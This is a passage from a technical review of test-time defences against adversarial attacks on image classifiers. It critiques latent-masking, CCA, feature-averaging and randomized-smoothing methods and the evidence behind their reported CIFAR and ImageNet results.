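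Researchers have found the same problem in real systems for explaining neural networks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that trains two networks together, one to choose the most informative pixels and one to classify from them. With only one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, the pair reached 96% accuracy, because the first network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

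Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask alone can give away. They used standard explanation methods to mark the important pixels in CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the marks without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. They also split the information that masked data carry about the class. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $z$ for the masked data and $I$ for mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another),

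$$I(z;C) = I(C;z\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid z).$$

The first term on the right is the information the remaining values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term is zero if the mask can be recovered from the masked data, for example when every masked value is replaced with a reserved value. Zeros in a penultimate layer identify the mask less reliably, because a unit can also output zero without being masked.

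*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition for preventing the choice of features from leaking information about the label or the removed features. The probability of choosing a given set of features may depend only on the values of the features in that set. The oracle's mask violates this condition because it also depends on the removed activations, the clean image and, through the attack, the label.

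A mask that a defender computes from the received image also depends on the activations it removes, but it can't add information from outside the image. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that features selected using only the input can't predict the class better, on average, than the whole input does, while features selected using the label can. The oracle's 81.63% is therefore not a fair estimate of what a defender could reach by searching around the received image, even with a perfect search.

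The mask is unlikely to explain all of the network's accuracy. The network trained with masks still classified 80.31% of clean images correctly without one, so it had learned much from the activations. But on attacked images, where the activations conflict, even a little information from the mask could determine the prediction.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Ozfatura and colleagues report no test that separates useful activations from an informative mask. Several would be cheap to run:

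| Control | If the consistent activations are enough | If the network reads the class from the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the mask's 512 zeros and ones alone | Accuracy can be as low as 10% | Accuracy well above 10% |
| Give an attacked image the mask of an image from another class | Errors mostly follow the attack | Answers shift towards the class of the borrowed mask |
| Train with random masks, then test with oracle masks | Accuracy stays high | Most of the gain disappears |
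| Build the attack without the correct label | Little change | Accuracy falls if the label leaks through the attack |

The simplest test is to classify images from the mask alone. Accuracy near 10% would largely refute the objection, but high accuracy would show only that the mask contains information about the class. Swapping masks between images would test whether the network uses that information.

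Training with random masks comes from Jethani and colleagues, who train their evaluating classifier on randomly chosen features so that it can't learn a code. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) notes that masks independent of both image and label carry no information about the class. The run that scored 39.3% is a rough version of this control, since that network had no chance to learn the oracle's patterns. Unfamiliar zeros can't explain its poor result, because they barely affected its clean accuracy. For now, the leak is therefore a serious rival explanation for much of the 34-point gain.

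### Units that respond to the same patterns

Even a mask that leaks nothing can remove only whole units. Suppose a unit's output of 1.8 consists of 1.0 from a dog's outline, which an attack can hardly change, and 0.8 from fine texture, which it can easily erase. Setting the unit to zero discards both contributions.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) treated each unit in the penultimate layer as a feature. They asked whether non-robust features respond to stray regularities in a dataset or to parts of the same objects that robust features detect. In the second case, a non-robust unit might respond to the texture of a dog's nose and a robust unit to the whole dog.

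To find out, they trained a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful, by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with randomly chosen new labels. They then built test images in which only robust features were useful. They made each one by altering a random photograph until its penultimate-layer activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of a chosen test image, and gave it that image's label. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the classifier should have done no better than guessing on these images.

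On CIFAR-10, it scored between 21% and 23% on these images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the new training labels followed a fixed permutation of the classes, so that robust features indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was then 11% to 14%, slightly above chance, but without entanglement it should have been below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, accuracy in the stricter version was 22% to 24%.

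Springer and colleagues provide evidence that some unsteady units respond to parts of the real object, which would help explain why masking the activations that move most can hurt. They do not show that a single unit combines steady and unsteady evidence, as in the dog example. They also limited the perturbation's total length rather than the change to each value, and the classifiers that relied on non-robust features had no adversarial training. How often units in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 mix the two kinds of evidence is still unknown.

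## Finding the stable activations from the received image alone

Without the oracle's clean image, a defender needs another reference to compare with the received image. Ozfatura and colleagues make one from the received image itself. Their method, the compressive counter-adversarial attack (CCA), uses a gradient search to find a nearby image with less total activation in the penultimate layer.

### How the search works

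CCA works like PGD with a different goal. PGD changes an image to raise the classification loss, which requires the correct label. CCA changes an image to lower the L1 norm of its penultimate activations, the sum of their absolute values. This requires no label, so a defender can run it on any photograph. The penultimate activations of a ResNet-18 are never negative, so the L1 norm is simply their sum. The search goes as follows:

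1. Start at the received image $\tilde{x}$, whether or not someone has attacked it.
2. Compute how fast the sum of the activations would change if each colour value rose a little.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the sum.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than 8/255 from its level in the received image. Return to step 2, and stop after ten rounds.

As a formula, with $\hat{x}_0 = \tilde{x}$,

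$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B_\epsilon(\tilde{x})}\big(\hat{x}_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \|h(\hat{x}_t)\|_1\big),$$

where $B_\epsilon(\tilde{x})$ is the epsilon-ball around the received image and $\alpha$ the step size. Ten rounds take ten passes forward and backward through the network, so classifying an image costs many times more than usual.

The argument for using a reference with little activation starts from an idealised case. Suppose that $k$ of the $d$ activations are inconsistent, and that each consistent one is larger than $\beta$ on the received image. A consistent activation changes by at most $\beta$ within the clean image's neighbourhood, so it stays above zero there. If some image in that neighbourhood has only $d-k$ activations above zero, the $k$ at zero must be the inconsistent ones. That image's activations already form the consensus representation, so the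 defender can classify from them without a mask.

Ozfatura and colleagues acknowledge that such an image may not exist. They still look for a sparse one, with few active units, because they believe that attacks mostly add false activation. CCA lowers the sum of the activations rather than the number of active units because that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search.

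### Whether attacks mainly add activation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers some support for this belief. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary, to examine ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. In the network's last stage, a clean image activated 126 patterns on average and an image attacked with PGD activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. In earlier stages the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4. Single-step FGSM attacks hardly changed the number in the last stage.

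Gorton and Lewis explain the increase by superposition, the idea that a network stores more patterns than it has units by letting the patterns overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated patterns slightly, and their overlaps add up to a large false signal. However, they counted active patterns, and a larger count doesn't imply a larger sum over units. CCA also runs on adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training removed most of the effect in Gorton and Lewis's small artificial networks. After that training, attacked inputs activated about as few patterns as clean ones.

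Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, looked at adversarially trained networks directly. They ranked the units of five CIFAR-10 networks by importance to each class, ran a 50-step PGD attack and recorded how the activations changed. These are the averages over the five networks:

| Units | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the correct class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
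| Important to the wrongly predicted class | +32.6% | – |
| Important to other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| Important to no class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

In these networks, a successful attack removes true evidence as well as adding false evidence. Xu and colleagues had found a similar mixture in ordinary ImageNet networks. The attack may even lower the sum, since the correct class's units are probably more active to begin with, so the same percentage change removes more activation from them than it adds to other units. Lowering the sum can remove activation that the attack added, but the goal doesn't include restoring what the attack removed. If CCA does restore some of the lost evidence, that is a side effect of changing the pixels.

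### Masking what changed or classifying the new image

There are two ways to use the image $\hat{x}$ that CCA produces. Latent masking with CCA (LM-CCA) compares the activations of $\hat{x}$ with those of the received image, zeroes the $k$ activations that differ most, and classifies the received image from the rest. During training the clean image is available, so LM-CCA uses it in place of $\hat{x}$ and runs CCA only at test time. Latent compression with CCA (LC-CCA) classifies $\hat{x}$ itself, both in training and at test time. It therefore doesn't need $k$, which LM-CCA fixes in advance even though the number of disturbed activations may vary with the image and the attack.

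The attacked image in the five-unit example had activations of 2.8, 0.3, 1.4, 2.1 and 0.1, which add up to 6.7. The clean image's add up to 5.5. With the original weights, class A (the correct one) scores unit 1, and class B scores 0.5 times unit 3 plus 1.5 times unit 4. The result depends on which unit the search lowers:

| Effect of the search | Sum afterwards | LC-CCA, A against B | LM-CCA with one masked unit, A against B |
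|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 4 falls from 2.1 to 0.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 2.05, correct | 2.8 to 0.7, correct |
| Unit 4 falls from 2.1 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.8 to 2.95, wrong | 2.8 to 0.7, correct |
| Unit 1 falls from 2.8 to 1.6 | 5.5 | 1.6 to 3.85, wrong | 0 to 3.85, wrong |

In LM-CCA, the search only has to identify the right unit, because the mask then removes that unit completely. If the search picks the wrong unit, the mask completely removes good evidence. With LC-CCA, both the benefit of a correct choice and the harm from a wrong one are smaller.

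The first and third searches both lower the sum by 1.2, so CCA's objective ranks them equally. CCA will mostly lower whichever units respond most strongly to small changes in the pixels. Unit 4 is plausibly one of them, since the attack has just moved it a long way with such changes. But a unit that carries good evidence can be just as sensitive. CCA also follows only one path through the neighbourhood, so it falls far short of fully checking the strict condition.

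### Results against PGD

With the same network and PGD attacks as in the oracle experiment, the main results after the last epoch of training were:

| Method | Label smoothing | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 47.33% | 84.68% | 23.87% | 58.97% |
| LM-CCA | 0.1 | 63.4% | 82.15% | 28.59% | 57.99% |
| LC-CCA | 0.2 | 54.63% | 82% | 29.3% | 57.58% |

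On CIFAR-10, LM-CCA raised robust accuracy by 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, which would be a very large improvement for such a small network. Its robust accuracy is still about 26 points below the 89.02% reached with the oracle's mask, using the same label smoothing and 50 masked units. All the robustness figures for CCA come from PGD attacks, and none come from an attack designed to defeat CCA.

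Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether CCA finds the right activations. A more direct measure, which the paper doesn't report, would be how many of the 50 units in CCA's mask also appear in the oracle's. Two random sets of 50 out of 512 share about five units on average, so an overlap of 30 would be strong evidence that the search works, and an overlap of six strong evidence that it doesn't.

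The CIFAR-100 gains partly reflect when training stopped. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training, and the table uses the last epoch. Ozfatura and colleagues also report results from the epoch that did best on 1,000 images held out from training. At that epoch, plain adversarial training reaches 28.61% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than LM-CCA's result in the table. When every method uses its best epoch, LM-CCA reaches 30.96% and LC-CCA 31.1%, a lead of about 2.5 points instead of five. On CIFAR-10, LM-CCA still leads, with 67.1% against 49.3%.

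LM-CCA's results depend heavily on the choice of epoch because its training is unstable. With smoothing of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from 64.58% at the best epoch to 55.1% at the last, while its clean accuracy rose from 74.57% to 79.49%. LC-CCA's training was more stable. Ozfatura and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a hybrid that would replace the most-changed activations with their lower values from the CCA image instead of with zeros.

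### The effect of label smoothing

LM-CCA is also sensitive to label smoothing, as the CIFAR-10 results after the last epoch show (robust accuracy before clean accuracy):

| Label smoothing | LM-CCA | LC-CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.64 / 79.47 | 55.8 / 80.21 |
| 0.1 | 63.4 / 82.15 | 56.86 / 79.12 |
| 0.15 | 62.21 / 81.75 | 55.53 / 79.68 |
| 0.2 | 55.1 / 79.49 | 54.63 / 82 |

LM-CCA's advantage over LC-CCA almost disappears at 0.05 and 0.2. Small differences between the methods deserve little weight anyway, because another table in the paper lists LM-CCA's figures for 0.05 under LC-CCA, apparently by mistake.

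The plain adversarial training in the comparison used no smoothing, so some of the gain could come from smoothing rather than from CCA. A baseline with smoothing of 0.1 would have shown how much.

Label smoothing can also make a network look more robust than it is. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with heavy smoothing (a factor of 0.9) and no adversarial training. It scored 74.83% under a 20-step PGD attack, better than two adversarially trained networks. But it scored only 6.86% under a stronger version of PGD that sets its own step size, and 0.15% under an attack with more varied starting points. Smoothing squeezes the class scores into a narrow range, and Fu and colleagues argue that the gradient can then lead an attack in a direction where the label never changes, even though other perturbations of the allowed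 size would change it.

This is probably a minor problem for CCA. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect only with factors above 0.3, and CCA's go no higher than 0.2. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, by Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), smoothing alone raised the accuracy under PGD of a ResNet-18 trained on single-step attacks from 0% to about 75%. The false gain shrank greatly when they trained on ten-step attacks, as Ozfatura and colleagues do. Fu and colleagues' network also did better against 20 steps than against ten, a typical sign of a failing attack. LM-CCA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead fell from 63.4% to 62.87% when the number of steps doubled to 40.

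### What happens to the activations

Ozfatura and colleagues show the activations of four test images that the network misclassified under attack and classified correctly after CCA. They compare each version with the clean image by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|_2\,\|h'\|_2},$$

which is 1 when two activation vectors have the same proportions. It ignores their overall size, which makes it a suitable measure here, since CCA lowers the sum by design. If CCA had merely shrunk every activation by the same factor, the similarity would not have changed.

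| Image | Label under attack | Similarity under attack | Similarity after CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Bird | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Cat | Frog | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Deer | Airplane | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Second cat | Bird | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In all four cases, CCA brought the proportions closer to those of the clean image. Ozfatura and colleagues could see no improvement in the pictures of the deer or the first cat, and conclude that CCA corrects the activations without necessarily repairing the image. But they chose these images because CCA had corrected the prediction, and they give no average over the test set. High similarity also does not guarantee the right label, since the network still classified the second cat as a bird when the similarity was 0.91.

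### The search can end too far from the clean image

CCA centres its search on the received image because the defender doesn't have the clean one. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the clean image and the attack raises it to 108, the most that a budget of 8 allows. CCA may then move it anywhere between 100 and 116. Four steps of 2 return the value to exactly 100 if lowering it reduces the sum of the activations, but take it to 116 if raising it reduces the sum. At 116, the value is 16 levels, or $2\epsilon$, from the clean value, twice as far as the attacker could have moved it.

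One such value is enough to put the whole image outside the clean image's neighbourhood. PGD typically moves many of the 3,072 values to the edge of their range, so CCA would have to move every one of these back towards its clean value to keep the image in the neighbourhood. Outside it, the definition of consistency no longer limits how much an activation can change. An activation that changes by at most $\beta$ between 92 and 108 may change far more at 116, and CCA can then damage the activations that the defender wants to keep. This problem doesn't arise if the received image is clean, because the value starts at 100 and stays between 92 and 108.

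Ozfatura and colleagues ran LC-CCA with an oracle that projects the result back into the ball around the clean image. With smoothing of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the oracle raised robust accuracy from 56.86% to 79.3% and clean accuracy from 79.12% to 90.48%. On CIFAR-100, it roughly doubled robust accuracy, from 28.36% to 58.12%. They conclude that leaving the ball is the main limitation of LC-CCA.

That conclusion gives too little weight to what the projection reveals about the clean image. In the earlier example, an ordinary search leaves the value at 108 between 100 and 116, and projection into the clean range, 92 to 108, then leaves it between 100 and 108. It can't end up further from the clean value of 100 than the attack had put it, and it may return to exactly 100. Even if CCA ignored the activations and moved each value up or down at random, the oracle would erase about half of the attack,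 because about half of the values at the edge would return to their clean levels and the rest would stay where they were. Running the experiment with random directions in place of CCA's would show how much of the 79.3% comes from this effect.

### Using the clean image only in training

A defender can't project into the clean ball at test time but can do so in training, where the clean images are available. Ozfatura and colleagues tried this with LC-CCA, and also tried making the clean ball slightly larger. At test time, all the networks ran CCA around the received image as before. With smoothing of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

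| Ball used for CCA in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around the attacked image, radius 8/255 | 55.8% | 80.21% |
| Around the clean image, radius 8/255 | 55.43% | 89.85% |
| Around the clean image, radius 9/255 | 59.87% | 88.78% |
| Around the clean image, radius 10/255 | 59.15% | 88.51% |

Moving the ball in training raised clean accuracy by almost ten points and left robust accuracy about the same. A likely reason is that the network trained on images much like those that CCA makes from a clean photograph, instead of images up to 16 levels away from the original. But attacked test images can still end up 16 levels away, and the network wasn't trained on images that far away. The slightly larger ball adds a little of that training, which may be why robust accuracy rose by four points.

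The oracle version with the same smoothing had almost the same clean accuracy, 89.78%, as expected, since its projection does not change a clean image. Its robust accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 55.43% for the network trained with the clean ball of the same radius. Knowing the clean image at test time therefore adds about 23 points of robust accuracy, and better training recovered only four of them.

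The best variant is 12.5 points more robust than plain adversarial training and four points more accurate on clean images. Gaining both is surprising, because increasing robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. This may be because CCA removes part of each training attack before the network sees the image, which makes training more like ordinary training. The network's own robustness might then be lower than the baseline's, with CCA making up the difference at test time. Testing these networks with CCA switched off would check this explanation. The variants are also as sensitive to smoothing as LM-CCA. With smoothing of 0.1, the network trained with the clean ball of radius 8/255 had a robust accuracy of only 49%.

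### Whether it is safe to shrink activations

Shrinking every penultimate activation by the same factor would do little harm, because the ranking of the classes would mostly stay the same. The class scores are $W h + b$, so halving $h$ halves the differences between them, except for the part contributed by the constants $b$. Harm would come mainly from shrinking some activations more than others, and large activations may have a special role.

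*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies the few activations in a network's hidden layers that grow to many times the size of the rest. Such activations were already known in language models, and the paper finds them in image classifiers too, including ResNet-18. They grow late in training, around the time ordinarily trained networks begin to resist very small attacks.

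The proposed mechanism concerns the points at which units switch on and off. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ switches where $w \cdot z + b = 0$, with $z$ the vector of activations it receives. The distance from $z$ to the nearest such point is

$$\frac{|w \cdot z + b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

If one entry of $z$ is very large and the unit's weight on it is nonzero, the numerator is large and a small change in $z$ can't switch the unit. If this holds for every unit, the network is linear in a small neighbourhood of the image. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation guarantees this in a simplified network, as long as the other activations and weights don't cancel its effect.

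They then set the four largest activations to zero in a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They counted how often its prediction stayed the same under AutoAttack, whether or not the prediction was right:

| Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% |
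| Four at random | 71.72% | 38.75% |

In a small language model, the same operation reduced the share of unchanged predictions from 59.38% to 1.95%. Very large activations can therefore help keep a prediction steady, and a method that lowers total activation regardless of what each unit does could in principle weaken that effect.

This probably does not happen in CCA. Fahradyan and colleagues changed the hidden layers directly, whereas CCA can change only the image, and by no more than 8 levels per value. Earlier work that they cite found that massive activations in language models hardly depend on the input, and that replacing them with their average value does almost no harm. CCA could barely shrink such an activation, and LM-CCA would count it as consistent and keep it. The mechanism also needs later units that can switch, but only a linear layer follows the penultimate one, so CCA could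 weaken the effect only by changing earlier layers along the way.

The experimental conditions also differ. The paper gives no results for removing large activations from ResNet-18. Its ResNet-18 had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training, because batch normalisation undoes the late rise in robustness. The attacks on ResNet-18 and the vision transformers used a budget of 0.0025, about a twelfth of 8/255.

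In a network trained on handwritten digits, the largest activations just before the last layer were in the same positions for images of the same digit and in different positions for different digits. This smaller finding bears more directly on CCA, because large activations there are evidence for a class, like unit 1 in the example, and shrinking them selectively would weaken the evidence for the right class. A network can learn to cope with this, at least on clean images. With smoothing of 0.05, the variants trained with the clean ball ran CCA on every clean test image and still classified 88% to 90% of them correctly, compared with 84.68% for plain adversarial training.

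## Averaging features over perturbed copies

Masking discards true evidence. To avoid this, a defender can keep all the activations and average them over many slightly altered copies of the received image. This works if the attack's effect on an activation varies from copy to copy and mostly cancels, while evidence from the object itself appears in every copy.

In the original five-unit example, the attack raised unit 4 from 0.0 to 2.1, and class B won by 3.85 to 2.8. Suppose unit 4 outputs 2.1 on the received image but only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 on three altered copies, while the other units stay the same. Its average over the four images is 0.8, which lowers B's score to 1.9, so A wins. The defender doesn't need to know which unit the attack changed. But if the unit's average stays above 1.4, B still wins.

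### Shifting the image and then the features

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, make the copies by shifting the image a few pixels. The name comes from signal processing. There, stochastic resonance means disturbing a signal slightly before each of many coarse measurements, so that their average recovers detail finer than the steps of the measuring device. The defence needs no training and works as follows:

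1. Choose a level $d$ and make one copy of the image for every shift of up to $d$ whole pixels in each direction. This gives $N = (2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d = 3$. Zeros fill the strip that a shift leaves empty at the edge.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer. The output is a feature map, a grid of positions with a list of activations at each.
3. Shift each feature map back by the distance its copy moved, so that a given position again refers to the same part of the original image.
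4. Average the $N$ maps and run the remaining layers once on the result.

With $g_i$ for the $i$-th shift, $\phi$ for the layers up to the chosen one and $A_{g_i}$ for the step that moves the feature map back, the averaged features are

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

One position in a feature map usually covers many pixels, so a three-pixel shift in the image is less than one position in the map. For vision transformers, Lao and colleagues therefore enlarge each copy's map to the size of the image by repeating its values, undo the shift, average the maps, and shrink the result to the original grid.

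Step 3 distinguishes the method from blurring by realigning the feature maps before they are averaged, so that each average combines several readings of the same part of the picture. Without realignment, averaging would blur the maps, because one position would combine a dog's ear from one copy with its forehead from another. The network receives only sharp images because the method averages feature maps rather than the shifted images themselves. Averaging the images would mix each pixel with its neighbours and remove fine detail before the network could use it.

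Even without an attack, the realigned features don't match the original ones perfectly. In a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, Lao and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.75, 0.59, 0.68 and 0.88 after the first to fourth blocks of layers. Averaging therefore removes some useful detail too.

### How much of the attack cancels

Let $v_i$ be the change that the attack causes in the realigned features of copy $i$. If the $v_i$ are about equally large and unrelated to each other, their average over $N$ copies is typically $1/\sqrt{N}$ times as large as a single $v_i$. With 49 copies, a seventh of the attack's effect would remain.

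The changes all come from the same perturbation, however, so they may well be related. If any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the remaining fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.3$ and 49 copies, this is 56%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 55%. The correlation also depends on the attack. A perturbation computed for the unshifted image need not have the same effect on shifted copies, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can look for one that does.

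### Results on CIFAR-10

Lao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 against four attacks at 8/255: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and Carlini–Wagner. For their "ensemble" figure, they count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

| Defence added at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02% | 45.90% |
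| Averaging the outputs | 85.25% | 50.60% |
| Averaging the features | 84.93% | 53.68% |
| Averaging the features, attacker optimises through the averaging | 84.93% | 50.95% |

Feature averaging hardly affected clean accuracy, whereas LM-CCA lowered it by 2.5 points. Only the last row comes from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew every shift and used the gradients from every copy. That attack reduced the gain by about a third, to five points. Lao and colleagues did not adaptively attack output averaging or the other test-time baselines, so the fair comparison for 50.95% is with the 45.90% of the network alone, which has no test-time step to exploit.

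Even 50.95% overestimates the feature-averaging network's accuracy under attack, since AutoAttack reduced it to 49.78%, compared with 44.11% for the network alone. That attack was not adapted to the averaging. There is no result for an adaptive version, which would probably lower the accuracy further.

Lao and colleagues argue that the time and memory needed for adaptive attacks are themselves a protection. Making the adaptive PGD images took eight times as long, and the memory needed for one ImageNet-sized image rose from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. The memory requirement is a weak obstacle because an attacker can compute the gradient for one copy at a time and add up the results. The defender also has to run up to 49 passes per image, although these run in parallel and added only 0.06 seconds on an older graphics card.

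### Averaging the outputs instead

Averaging outputs is older and simpler than averaging features. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) give the network the input image, its mirror image and a few slightly shifted crops, then average the class scores. They fixed the crops in advance and used only operations that let gradients pass, so that AutoAttack could target the complete system, including the averaging.

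Under that test, averaging raised the robust accuracy of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by 1.26 to 2.74 points, with a mean of 2.04. On CIFAR-100 the mean gain was 1.29 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.3 points. These gains are small but fairly trustworthy, because the attack was designed to account for the defence and every network improved.

The two papers report different baseline accuracies for what is probably the same network. For a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Lao and colleagues report that feature averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.81% to 54.02%. Pérez and colleagues tested a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy, 84.92%, and measured 53.11% under AutoAttack without averaging and 55.49% with output averaging. If both groups used the same published weights, most of the seven-point gain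 comes from Lao and colleagues' unusually low baseline.

It is also doubtful that averaging features rather than outputs explains the three-point lead in the table above. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the averaging takes place just before the final linear layer. The class scores there are $W h + b$, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(W h_i + b\big) = W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i\Big) + b,$$

and averaging the features gives exactly the same scores as averaging the scores of the copies. Moving the feature maps back makes little difference either, because each penultimate activation of a ResNet-18 is already an average over all positions and a small shift changes it only at the edges. The lead probably comes from using different copies, a full grid of shifts in one case and mirror images and crops in the other.

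Averaging features instead of outputs can make a difference when non-linear layers follow the averaging. Lao and colleagues compared the two, using the same shifts for both, in a network that estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. Averaging the features gave smaller errors under attack than averaging the outputs.

### Results on ImageNet

Lao and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with a ViT-Small, a small vision transformer whose clean accuracy was 72.9%. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 4.51% without a defence, 11.66% with nine copies, 18.78% with 25 and 25.77% with 49. At 1/255, accuracy with 49 copies was 62.08%. None of these attacks was adaptive, so the results show that perturbations made for one position of the image work less well after small shifts, but not what an attacker who optimised over all 49 copies could do.

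Results for networks without adversarial training are especially likely to mislead. Averaging raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, another patch-based network, from 0.03% to 65.38% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 49.78% under AutoAttack. Small shifts alone seem very unlikely to do better than adversarial training. When Pérez and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 through its averaging, with a budget of only 2/255, output averaging raised its accuracy from 16.18% to 29.81%.

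The ImageNet attacks may also have been weak. Raising the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy only from 15.21% to 8.51%. A well-tuned attack at 8/255 would normally bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero.

Averaging after the second block of the same ResNet-50 gave the highest accuracy at 8/255, 24.88%, compared with 16.91% after the first convolution, 22.44% after the first block and 21.76% after the third. Lao and colleagues suggest that features beyond the second block follow shifts of the image less closely. Their measurements do not fit this, since the realigned features matched the originals better after the third block (0.68) than after the second (0.59).

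### Randomized smoothing: a vote with a guarantee

Averaging can also provide a mathematical guarantee if the copies contain random noise and the defender uses enough of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

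$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every colour value. The consensus is over the copies' predicted labels rather than their activations. Two copies can receive the same label because of quite different features, and each label counts equally whether its lead over the other classes is narrow or wide.

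Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer of $g$. The length here is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left.

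When $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the standard normal quantiles at $p_A$ and $p_B$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is $R = 0.25 \times 4.652$, or about 1.16. If $p_A$ falls to 0.9 and $p_B$ rises to 0.1, the radius shrinks to about 0.64.

The proof asks how bad $f$ could be, given only these probabilities. When an attack moves the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The worst possible $f$ puts all its wrong answers on the side towards which the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that even for this $f$, the right label keeps a probability of

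$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

when there are two classes. In the example, a perturbation of length 1.0 lowers it from 0.99 to at worst 0.63, still a majority. At length 1.16 it reaches one half. The bound is tight, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

As noted earlier, random samples can't support a worst-case claim about $f$, which may still misclassify images very close to $x$. The guarantee covers only $g$, which takes a vote over perturbed copies of the input. This vote changes slowly as the input changes, however erratic the individual votes are, and random samples can properly estimate it.

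The same reasoning applies to activations. Cohen and colleagues cite a later, more general theorem that covers any function with values between 0 and 1, such as an activation that has been rescaled and capped. If $\hat h(x)$ is the function's average over the noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an average of 0.9 at $x$ can't fall below about 0.78 anywhere within a distance of 0.25. A defender can therefore make every activation consistent by averaging it over noise, without searching for those that already were. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the averaged activations still distinguish the classes.

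### What the guarantee costs

The defender can only estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius stays just under $4\sigma$. Predicting a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the method returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

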